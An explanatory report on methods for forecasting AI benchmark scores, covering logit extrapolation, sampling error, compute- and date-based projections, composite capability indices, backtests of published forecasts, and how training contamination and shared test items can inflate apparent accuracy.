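# Forecasting AI benchmark scores: methods, accuracy, and the effects of shared test questions and training contamination

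## What is a benchmark score, and what does forecasting one involve?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, that researchers use to measure and compare AI models. Benchmark forecasting means predicting scores before anyone has measured them. A forecast may be about next year's best model, a model still in training, or an existing model that nobody has run on the whole benchmark.

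Forecasts of benchmark scores have several uses. OpenAI argued in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that estimating a model's abilities before training it can improve decisions about alignment, safety and deployment. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) want to know when AI agents will cross critical thresholds, so that society can prepare. The research organisations Epoch AI and METR track trends in scores and extrapolate them, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats that work as one of the main inputs to forecasts of human-level AI. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) point out in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* that anyone who picks a model for its benchmark score is also forecasting, because they are using its results on old material to predict how well it will do on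 new material.

### Items and scores

Each question or task in a benchmark is called an item. Most items are marked 1 or 0 using a stored answer or an automatic check, and a model's score is the share of items it gets right. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the stored answer. An aggregate score is either an average over one benchmark's items or, as in composite indices, a combination of several benchmarks' scores.

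Benchmark scores tend to rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, because on many tests most items are of medium difficulty. While models are weak, an improvement lets them solve a few more easy items, and the score hardly changes. Once models reach medium difficulty, an improvement of the same size lets them solve many more. Near the top of the scale, only the hardest items and any with wrong stored answers remain, so further progress adds only a point or two.

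MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, shows why this matters for extrapolation. The best models went from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% by 2024. A straight line through those two points reaches 128% in 2028, which is impossible. Forecasters avoid the problem by converting the score p to its logit, log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit. The logit of 44% is −0.24 and that of 86% is 1.82. Another rise of the same size gives 3.87, and converting back gives 98%. So a straight line in logits is an S-curve in scores:

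score = 1/(1 + e^−(ax + b))

Here x is whatever the forecaster extrapolates from, such as release date or the logarithm of training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model), and a and b are numbers fitted to past models.

A forecaster has to assume a minimum and a maximum score for the curve. Guessing gets 25% on a test with four options per question, so the curve for that test should start at 25% rather than zero. For RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks where scores can exceed 1, Pimpale and colleagues set the maximum at 1.67.

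Benchmarks also measure ability poorly near both ends of the scale. On a 100-item test, going from 50 right answers to 51 moves the logit by 0.04, while going from 98 to 99 moves it by 0.70, so near the ceiling a single lucky answer can look like a large improvement. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that a test can also be so hard for a group of models that it shows no difference between them. As a result, the steep middle of the curve is hard to predict from low-scoring models alone, as Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) reports. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found that 29 of 60 benchmarks were saturated, meaning that their top models scored near the observed ceiling and were statistically indistinguishable.

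### Sampling error

A benchmark holds only a few of the items that its makers could have written, so part of any score is the luck of the draw. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random sample from a much larger, unseen pool. If a model gets a share p of n independent items right, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error is roughly the typical distance between the measured share of correct answers and the share the model would get on the whole pool of items. For a model that scores 80% on a test of 500 items, the size of the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 percentage points. On a test of 30 items, the size of one year's two papers of the American mathematics competition AIME, it is √(0.8 × 0.2/30), or 7.3 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to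 each side, so it runs from 76.5% to 83.5% on the longer test and from 65.7% to 94.3% on the shorter one. Halving the standard error requires four times as many items.

The formula is unreliable on very small tests. It gives a model that answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly a standard error of zero, even though the model's true accuracy may be below 100%. In simulations from *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 items. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, neither of which shrinks to zero width at a score of 0% or 100%.

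The formula also assumes that items are independent, and often they are not. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew repeated samples of 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, which produces many variants of each question from a template. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the sample had ten variants from each of ten templates. On SWE-bench Verified, the standard deviation was 7.1 points for 40 random tasks, about what the formula predicts, and 9.0 points for 40 tasks from just two software projects. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark papers and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

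### Three forecasting tasks

Researchers use much the same words for three problems that differ in what the forecaster already knows.

One kind of forecast predicts the frontier score, the best score that any model will have reached by some future date. The forecaster does not know which model will hold the record, who will build it or how. Pimpale and colleagues therefore use information that is public even for secretive companies, mainly release dates and ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers.

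Predicting the score of one particular new model is a different task, usually done by the model's developer, who knows the training method and the compute and can train small models the same way. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It then extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and registered its predictions before GPT-4's training ended. The predictions were close, except on the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. A developer can also extrapolate from copies of the same model saved earlier in training, as *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) does.

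The remaining task is to infer an existing model's full score from its answers to part of the test, which saves the expense of running it on every item. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, treat this as ordinary regression. Using models that have already answered every item, they learn how answers to a chosen subset relate to the full score, then apply that relation to a new model that has answered only the subset. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) covers the more general problem of estimating a model's score from whatever evaluation data exist, including when the model has answered none of the items in question.

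Accuracy on one of these tasks is very weak evidence of accuracy on the others. Estimating a missing score for a model that has many similar models is far easier than predicting what the record score will be in two years, so an error of two points on the first task is no reason to expect the same error on the second.

### The published number and the ability behind it

Forecasters can try to predict either the score that somebody will publish or the ability that the score is meant to measure. Social scientists call such an ability a construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that nobody can measure a construct directly, the way one measures a person's height. The score is only an indicator of the ability.

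Part of the gap is statistical. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact items in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar items. The simple standard error above fits generalized accuracy and is too wide for benchmark accuracy. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, notes that two models may differ significantly on the exact items in GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 graduate-level science questions, without differing significantly on the wider population. The published score is easier to forecast than ability because every model on the trend line answered the same items. If those items are unrepresentative, they affect every model's score, which a forecaster of ability has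 to account for but a forecaster of the published score can largely ignore.

The rest of the gap between score and ability depends on how well the test items represent the ability. AIME forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues note that results on such problems would not predict performance with larger numbers, where language models struggle. Someone could therefore forecast AIME scores perfectly and still misjudge how good models are at mathematics in general.

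Two further problems, contamination and shared items, can make a forecast look better than it is. Contamination means that a model's training data includes test items, their answers or close variants. Shared items are items that appear in two tests, or in both the data used to predict and the score being predicted. If each generation of models was trained on a little more of a test, scores on that test rise along a smooth curve that extrapolates well. The forecast of the published score then succeeds, even though ability on new items may have grown much less.

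Even accurate scores on uncontaminated items can mislead about how a model will do on later items. Thomas and colleagues sorted test items by the year of the underlying text and ran the same models on each year's items. On more recent material, two GPT-5.6 models did worse at predicting scientific citations but better at answering questions about the news. A single average over all the years would therefore have misstated how well they would do on newer items.

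A forecaster can also judge the models correctly but get the score wrong because somebody ran the test differently. Scores on agent benchmarks depend heavily on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its prompts and tools and lets it act. In a newsletter post on how evaluators run benchmarks, Epoch AI says that switching scaffolds changes scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Pimpale and colleagues got about 33% on that benchmark from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with their own simple scaffold, while the best public entry using the same model scored 62.2%. They therefore published two forecasts for January 2026, 54% with a basic scaffold and 87% with the best available. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, sensibly concludes that a score belongs to a particular combination of model, test version, protocol, budget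 and date. A forecast that doesn't specify these can't be checked against a single score.

### Measuring the error of a forecast

A forecast's miss is the difference between the predicted score and the actual one. Researchers summarise many misses in a few standard ways:

- Mean absolute error is the average size of the misses, ignoring their direction.
- Median absolute error is the middle miss when one ranks them by size.
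- Root mean squared error is the square root of the average squared miss. It gives large misses extra weight.
- The Brier score is for forecasts that take the form of probabilities. It is the average of (f − o)², where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

The choice of error measure matters when a method is usually accurate but occasionally far off. Misses of 2, 2, 3, 3 and 20 points have a median of 3, a mean of 6 and a root mean squared error of 9.2. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance that the frontier score will pass some threshold by December gets a Brier score of 0.04 if it does and 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Lower is better on all four measures, although some papers rescale the Brier score into an index where higher is better.

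These numbers mean little without a simple baseline to compare them with. For the yearly scores in their study, Thomas and colleagues found that repeating the latest year's result had a mean absolute error about one-third lower than averaging all earlier years. A more elaborate method is worth using only if it is more accurate than repeating the latest result.

Waiting years to test a forecasting method is impractical, so most evidence on accuracy comes from backtests. In a backtest, researchers fit the method to data up to a past date and score its predictions against later results. Pimpale and colleagues split 38 models into four groups by release order, then predicted each later group from all the groups before it. Epoch AI instead held out the models with the highest effective compute, which tests extrapolation to larger models and only indirectly to later ones.

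A backtest is reliable only if the forecaster doesn't already know the outcome. Human forecasters remember what happened, and a language model may have read about it. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) therefore restricts AI forecasters' searches to material published before each question's date. The benchmark is also designed to be updated with newer questions, so that they stay more recent than the models' training data. Backtests of frontier performance have little data because a frontier contains few models by definition, and Pimpale and colleagues warn that their measured errors for it are noisy. Researchers can also try several methods and recommend whichever did best on the past data, which makes that method look more accurate than it is. Registering a prediction in advance, as OpenAI did with HumanEval, prevents this, though a company still decides which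 of its predictions to publish.

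## How are scores projected from release dates and training compute?

The simplest forecasts use past scores and one other number for each model, usually its release date or training compute. The forecaster fits a straight line to the logits of the scores and extends it to the date or amount of compute in question.

Suppose the frontier score on a test rises from 40% to 60% in a year. The logits of these scores are −0.405 and 0.405, so a straight line through them rises by 0.811 a year. It reaches 1.216 (a score of 77%) one year later and 2.027 (88%) the year after that. The calculation is easier with odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. The odds rose from 0.67 to 1.5, a factor of 2.25, and a straight line in logits multiplies them by the same factor every year.

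| Year | Straight line in percentages | Straight line in logits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (measured) | 40% | 40% |
| 1 (measured) | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 80% | 77% |
| 3 | 100% | 88% |
| 4 | 120% | 94% |

The two methods give nearly the same forecast one year ahead, but two years ahead one predicts a perfect score and the other predicts that an eighth of the items will still be unsolved.

The forecast also depends on the floor and ceiling of the curve. If a tenth of the items have wrong stored answers and the best achievable score is 90%, the forecast is 75% for year 2 and 83% for year 3. If the test has four options per question and guessing gets 25%, the forecast is 82% and 94% for the same years. All of these curves pass exactly through the two measured points, so those points can't be used to choose between them. Small measurement errors also change the forecast. If the measured scores had been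 43% and 57%, the forecast for year 3 would be 80%, and with 37% and 63% it would be 93%.

Real forecasts use more than two points, so the forecaster must choose which models to include. To forecast the frontier, Pimpale and colleagues keep a model only if no earlier model scored higher. A curve fitted to all models describes the typical model instead.

Forecasters who use release dates assume that growth in compute spending and improvements in training methods will together continue at their past pace. Those who use training compute assume that a given amount of compute will always produce the same score, so that better training methods make no difference. They also need a separate forecast of how much compute developers will use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the training compute of frontier models has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold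 a year since 2010. At that rate, compute increases tenfold every 1.3 to 1.7 years, and as long as the rate holds, release date and compute give much the same information about frontier models.

### How well training compute predicted scores

In a 2023 study for Epoch AI, David Owen tested compute-based forecasts of scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. The study covered 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, and the largest model used about 100,000 times as much training compute as the smallest.

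Raw compute is a slightly misleading measure of how good a model should be. It is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Developers often train a small model on a huge amount of text, because small models are cheap to run, even though a larger model trained on less text would have reached the same quality with less compute. Owen corrected for this by first estimating each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from a scaling law of the form

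loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E, A, B, α and β are constants. Owen then gave each model the smallest amount of compute that could have reached that loss, and fitted an S-curve to scores against this "scaled compute".

In the backtest on held-out high-compute models, the mean absolute error on the aggregate scores was 6 percentage points for predictions up to a tenfold increase in compute, and errors grew with larger increases. That is useful accuracy for an increase that frontier models make in about a year and a half, though the held-out models dated from the same era as the ones used for fitting. Extrapolating beyond the data, Owen projected that BIG-Bench scores would pass the human level of 80% at around 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations) of scaled compute, with about a 90% chance of doing so by 5 × 10²⁶. At the growth rates above, compute takes more than a year to grow from the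 lower figure to the higher one.

Scores on single tasks were harder to predict. Owen predicted more than half of them with an error below 10%, but some predictions were far off, especially for multiple-choice tasks. The fits were still clearly more accurate than guessing each task's average score.

A May 2022 post, *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, had found less predictability in single tasks. It tested whether the tasks that improved most between a small version of DeepMind's Gopher language model and the 7-billion-parameter version also improved most between the 7-billion and 280-billion-parameter versions. The correlation was about zero. It was also about zero between Gopher and its successor, Chinchilla, and for Google's PaLM the first gain explained only 4% of the variation in the second. Using logits for the Gopher data made no difference.

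Commenters blamed noise, since many MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions. The author correctly replied that noise alone should make the correlation negative. If a task's scores on three successive models are a, b and c, the two gains are b − a and c − b, so a lucky result on the middle model raises the first gain and lowers the second. If the scores were only noise, in equal amounts for each model, the correlation would be −0.5. As one commenter pointed out, a correlation of zero therefore means that some tasks did improve faster than others, by just enough to cancel the noise's effect.

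The post shows that a task's latest gain poorly predicts its next one, a weaker claim than its title suggests. Three scores per task are too few to fit an S-curve. Owen used many more model sizes and found substantial predictability in individual tasks, and attributed the earlier pessimism to analyses of only a handful of models.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Owen's worst errors came on multiple-choice tasks, and Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, give a good explanation. They studied five families of open models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. In the usual procedure, the model doesn't write an answer. Researchers read off the probability it gives to each option and turn those numbers into a mark:

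1. Take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct option, out of all the text it could have produced.
2. Convert the logarithm back to a probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the listed options, so that the options add up to 1.
4. Mark the item right if the correct option has the highest probability.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured, for each item, how strongly the value at every step correlated with training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of items had a correlation above 0.75 at step 1. Step 2 leaves the ranking of models unchanged, so rank correlations stayed the same. At step 3, only 40% of items had a correlation above 0.75, and step 4 lowered the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

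Multiple-choice scores are hard to project from training compute because they depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options as well as the correct one. Suppose a model gives the correct option on a four-option question a probability of 0.4. It gets the item right if the other three options have 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them has 0.6. A larger model can even do worse than a smaller one while giving the correct option a higher probability. For example, a small model that gives the correct option 0.10 and no other option more than 0.05 scores 1 on the item, while a larger model that gives the correct option 0.30 and a wrong one 0.35 scores 0.

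Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probability on the wrong options typically also rises with compute, but unevenly. For a given probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. Averaging over many items doesn't cancel this variation, because its effect on an item's score depends on whether a wrong option was close to overtaking the right one. Replacing accuracy with the Brier score, which gives partial credit for probabilities, didn't restore the lost predictability. The finding applies less directly to current models, which usually write out their reasoning and an answer.

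Forecasters can instead predict a quantity that changes more smoothly than accuracy. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* does this for a single model during training. It fits the curve a − b·t^(−c), where t is training time, to several candidate measures over the early part of training, and selects the one that best predicts a later part. During post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw text predictor into a useful assistant, extrapolating the chosen measures to nearly twice the training compute gave an average error of 3.8% of their range. Their rank correlation with actual accuracy averaged 0.84. The measures are therefore good for judging which version of a model will do better, but forecasting the score itself still requires converting them into accuracy.

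### Predicting one benchmark from others

Compute is also an imperfect predictor because two developers can use the same amount and get very different models. A curve fitted to one model family may therefore not fit another, and a single family usually has only three to five sizes, which is too few to fit a reliable curve.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) replaced compute with a measure of ability calculated from benchmark scores. They collected the scores of 77 base models (models before post-training) from 21 families on common benchmarks such as MMLU and HumanEval. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models, then the one that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component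 was roughly an average of all the benchmarks and explained nearly 80% of the variation. The second emphasised mathematics and programming, the third emphasised mainly programming, and the three together explained about 97%.

Their model has two parts. For model m in family f, with training compute C:

ability of m = θ_f × log C + ν_f

logit(score of m on the target test) = β × (ability of m) + α

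Ability here is the list of three component values, and β gives each a weight. The parameters θ_f and ν_f differ between families because some developers get more ability out of their compute than others, while β and α are the same for all families. Within families, PC-1 rose with the logarithm of compute, which explained over 90% of its variation.

Ruan and colleagues fitted the second equation to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, and used it to predict the scores of 30 larger ones. They chose tasks that other researchers had called "emergent" because scores seemed to jump suddenly at some model size. With enough models on the graph, the jumps were steep but smooth S-curves, and the component values predicted the larger models' scores much better than compute did. The team also registered predictions in May 2024 and checked them in September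 on 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. These predictions held up well for the tasks the team highlighted.

They also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from weaker models' results. The test was limited, since it held out only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one agent benchmark and only GPT-4 on the other. More importantly, the prediction used GPT-4's own scores on ordinary benchmarks. For a model that already exists, this method costs less than running the agent benchmark, but it can't be used to predict next year's model's score until somebody has tested that model on other benchmarks.

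The forecaster has to assume that the relation between the ordinary benchmarks and the target test will hold for new models. A developer who trained heavily on the ordinary benchmarks would change that relation, and Ruan and colleagues say that their assumptions don't account for contamination.

### One-step and two-step forecasts

Pimpale and colleagues turned this idea into a method for forecasting the frontier. In a one-step forecast, they fit an S-curve directly from release date or compute to the score. In a two-step forecast, they first fit a straight line from date or compute to a general measure of ability, then an S-curve from ability to the score:

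ability = c × (date or log compute) + d

logit(score) = g × ability + h

Here c, d, g and h are fitted numbers. The researchers tried PC-1 and the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena as measures of ability. Elo, a system from chess, calculates ratings from wins and losses, which in Chatbot Arena are decided by users' votes. It has no upper limit, whereas PC-1 stops being informative once models score near the maximum on the benchmarks behind it. But an Elo rating only measures a model relative to the others in the pool.

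Scores can be projected from either release date or training compute, directly or through one of two measures of ability, which gives six methods. The methods that first predict ability and then convert it to a score make better use of scarce data, because only the first step has to rely on the few frontier models. The second step can use every model with a score, assuming weak and strong models follow the same curve.

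The backtest used six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The root mean squared errors for frontier models, in percentage points, were:

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct (one-step) | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date predicted frontier scores better than compute did in both two-step methods. In a separate test on all 38 models, compute was the better predictor, with an error of 10.2 points against 14.6 for release date. This is probably because developers release small, weak models all the time, so release date is a poor predictor of an average model's score. A record-setting model, however, usually reflects the compute and methods of its day. The exact ranking of the six methods is unreliable because some test periods lasted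 only two months and included few frontier models.

For their real forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues predicted Elo from release date and then benchmark score from Elo. They chose this route, the second-best, because it needs only public data. Compute figures have since become even scarcer. Costa audited 62 selected models in August 2026 and found compute estimates for all 35 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, but for only 8 of the 27 closed ones, none of them from 2026. Closed models set most records, so forecasters outside the companies often have to use release dates for them.

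### How the 2025 forecasts turned out

Pimpale and colleagues published forecasts in early 2025 for three agent benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, the cybersecurity test Cybench, and RE-Bench, where a score of 1 is the level of human experts. They predicted scores for January 2026 and the dates when models would reach a high threshold. The "basic" rows below are for a simple scaffold, and the "best" rows are for the best one available.

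| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026 | Actual, around the end of 2025 | Threshold | Forecast date | Reached by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, basic | 54% | about 76% | 90% | January 2028 | September 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified, best | 87% | 80.9% | 90% | March 2026 | April 2026 |
| Cybench, best | 66% | 82% | 90% | December 2026 | April 2026 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.13 | 1 | December 2026 | end of 2025 |

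The actual scores of 80.9%, 82% and 1.13 come from Epoch AI's review of a survey that asked people to forecast the same benchmarks. The RE-Bench figure covers only five of the seven tasks. For the basic scaffold, the closest comparison is Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), which ranks models that are each given a single tool for running commands. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025, scored 76.4% there. Pimpale and colleagues' scaffold had slightly different tools and a limit of 50 messages, so the comparison is rough, but the forecast was about 22 points too low.

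The April 2026 entries refer to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic (2026) announced on April 7. It scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified and solved all 35 Cybench challenges that Anthropic ran.

Most of the forecasts were too low, as Pimpale and colleagues had warned they might be. They had fitted their curves almost entirely to models that improved through more pre-training, the initial stage of learning from large amounts of text. Reasoning models, which also improve by working longer on each problem, were just arriving. The final scores aren't enough to identify which step of the forecast failed. Elo ratings may have risen faster than projected, or the newer models may have been better at agent tasks than their ratings implied.

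The forecast for SWE-bench Verified with the best scaffold looks excellent by comparison, since its predicted date for reaching 90% was only about a month too early. That was partly luck, because progress was uneven. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% in February 2026, about the same as the record at the end of 2025, and then Mythos Preview scored 13 points higher. The 95% interval for the date, October 2025 to September 2027, better reflects the method's uncertainty. For RE-Bench, the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to be much use for planning.

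SWE-bench Verified also shows how hard it is to choose the ceiling in advance. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives an estimate that 5% to 10% of the items are faulty, so a forecaster could reasonably have set the ceiling at 90% or 95%. But by September 2026 Claude Opus 5 had scored 97% in Vals AI's ranking, either because models can pass many of the faulty items or because the solutions were in their training data.

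The test can also change during the forecast period. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, computing environments and token limits for this benchmark, and scores rose significantly. It re-ran key models, and its default graph now shows only the new results. Joining the old and new series would make the effect of these upgrades look like a jump in the models' ability.

Benchmarks eventually become too easy to be worth running, as Vals AI has decided about this one. The forecaster can then switch to a harder test or extrapolate a composite score like the one in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Costa checked how well one test's scores can continue another's, using six models with scores on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In logits, a gain of 1 on MMLU went with a gain of 0.98 on MMLU-Pro, so converting between them was close to subtracting a constant. In raw percentages,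 a gain of one point went with a gain of 1.31 points. This modestly supports working in logits, but with six models Costa could reliably detect only departures of about 25% or more from a constant shift.

### The best score for a given amount of compute

All the curves so far are sensitive to which models are in the data. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate the score a developer with a given compute budget can expect to reach with good post-training. They use the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute, which is close to the highest score but can't be moved much by a single outlier. They model this percentile as an S-curve in log compute with an adjustable floor and ceiling. To fit the curve, they penalise a model above it about 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below, which pushes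 the curve up until only about 2% of models remain above it.

Their data cover about 7,000 checkpoints (saved versions of models) from 2022 to 2026, including more than 2,000 that they tested themselves. For a pre-training budget of 10²⁴ FLOP, the curves give attainable scores of 83% on IFEval (a test of following instructions), 56% on MMLU-Pro and 54% on MATH Level 5 (a set of hard competition problems).

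To test whether the curves hold for later models, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods between 2022 and March 2025, fitted the curve on each period and tested it on the next. Their main measure was coverage error, which is −1 percentage point if 97% of the new models fall below a curve meant to sit above 98% of them. On four of the six benchmarks, the error stayed within 2 percentage points.

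An error of −2 points is larger than it sounds. Only 2% of models should be above the line, so it means that twice as many were above it as intended. Coverage also counts how many models beat the curve without considering by how much. A flat line that ignored compute had an average error of just 3.6 points across all six benchmarks, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve. The tests included only amounts of compute that appeared in both periods. They show that the curves stay roughly valid for a few months within that range, but they did not cover larger amounts.

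The two exceptions were MATH Level 5 and, to a lesser extent, IFEval, where too many new models scored above the old curve. Zhang and colleagues fitted a second model using parameter count and release date, and estimated that the attainable MATH Level 5 score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, the estimate rose from 15% to 52%.

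Post-training probably explains much of the difference. Base models already scored close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, so post-training could add little there, while on MATH Level 5 and IFEval they were far below it. A forecaster who uses pre-training compute assumes that post-training methods will stay as good as they were in the data, but those methods improved quickly in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues suggest refitting the curve once clearly more than 2% of new models beat it, though by then forecasts from the old curve will already have been too low.

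## Can many benchmarks be combined into one index and the index extrapolated?

A single benchmark gives only a short time series, because it can't separate models that score close to its minimum or maximum. A new benchmark may be useful for a year or two, or only a few months, before researchers replace it with a harder one and have to start a new trend line.

A composite index joins these short series into a long one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI launched with nearly 40 benchmarks, gives each model a single score, even if the models were evaluated on different benchmarks. It uses the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind.

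### How the index works

The method gives each model one number and each benchmark two:

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

σ is the S-curve that turns a logit back into a score, C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability, and is low for a benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard items. The main version of the equation lets every score run from 0% to 100%, so it does not account for lucky guesses or errors in the answer key.

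The equation is from item response theory, the branch of statistics that psychologists use to analyse exams, but it treats a whole benchmark as one exam question. It doesn't include release dates or training compute, so any trend over time in the capabilities comes from the scores alone.

The researchers fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is under a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. When the same models are tested on two benchmarks, their scores show how much harder one is than the other. Chains of these overlaps allow the fit to compare two models that have no benchmark in common. The researchers dropped models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because those models would add little to these links.

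The scale also needs a zero and a unit. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving every slope. The researchers therefore fixed the difficulty of one benchmark, an older test of common-sense reasoning called WinoGrande, at 0 and its slope at 1.

A small example shows how the links work. Model A has taken an easy benchmark and a hard one, while model B has taken only the hard one:

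| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 75% | 25% |
| Model B | not tested | 50% |

Suppose the easy benchmark sets the scale, with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and the hard benchmark also has a slope of 1.

1. Model A's 75% on the easy benchmark has a logit of 1.10, so its capability is 1.10.
2. Its 25% on the hard benchmark has a logit of −1.10, so the hard benchmark is 1.10 above model A, at a difficulty of 2.20.
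3. Model B scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so its capability is also 2.20.
4. The predicted score for model B on the easy benchmark is σ(2.20), or 90%.

The prediction depends on the assumed slope. If the hard benchmark had a slope of 2, its difficulty and model B's capability would both be 1.65, and the predicted score would be 84%. Three scores can't determine the slope, because there are four unknowns: two capabilities, one difficulty and one slope. Testing model B on the easy benchmark would supply the fourth score needed. The real data has far more scores than unknowns, and no set of values fits every score exactly. The fitting procedure therefore minimizes the total squared error, with a mild penalty on extreme values.

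For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the fitted equation explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores. The estimates are least reliable for the newest and hardest benchmarks, on which nearly every model scores close to zero. The researchers think the fit overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are. A forecaster who converts a future index value into a score on one of them is therefore likely to predict too low a score.

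### Extrapolating the index

The capability of record-setting models rose roughly in a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). At that rate, scores rise from 10% to 90% in two years on a benchmark with a slope of 4, and in one year on a benchmark with a slope of 8. Extending the line gave a forecast of about 4.4 units for October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5 and 1.60 for the original GPT-4.

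The researchers also backtested the straight line from September 2024, just before the first reasoning models. They chose the date to be as unfavourable as possible, and every model that set a record after that date was a reasoning model. The line slightly underestimated progress over the following year.

The paper's forecast is now old enough to check roughly. Epoch AI sets the ECI's scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. These models are 0.84 units apart in the paper, so one of the paper's units is about 24 ECI points, and its trend of 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year. In ECI points, the forecast for October 2028 is about 192, and the trend reaches about 167 in November 2026. The actual record that month was 174, so after about a year the forecast was about 7 points too low, or half a year behind.

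The index also provides a check on forecasts from training compute, which leave out improvements in training methods. The researchers compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability rises with compute alone. They attributed the rest of the frontier's rise to better training methods, and calculated that these cut the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. This figure is very uncertain, since the estimates ranged from no reduction to a factor of 50. But if it is roughly right, a curve fitted to compute and scores goes out of date within a year.

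### Has progress sped up?

A long series can show whether progress is accelerating. If it is, a straight line through all the data will give forecasts that are too low. The simplest test fits two connected lines instead of one and compares their slopes. To see how well such a test works, *Rosetta Stone* simulated benchmark scores for models whose rate of progress suddenly doubled. With moderate noise, the test detected the change within two to three months.

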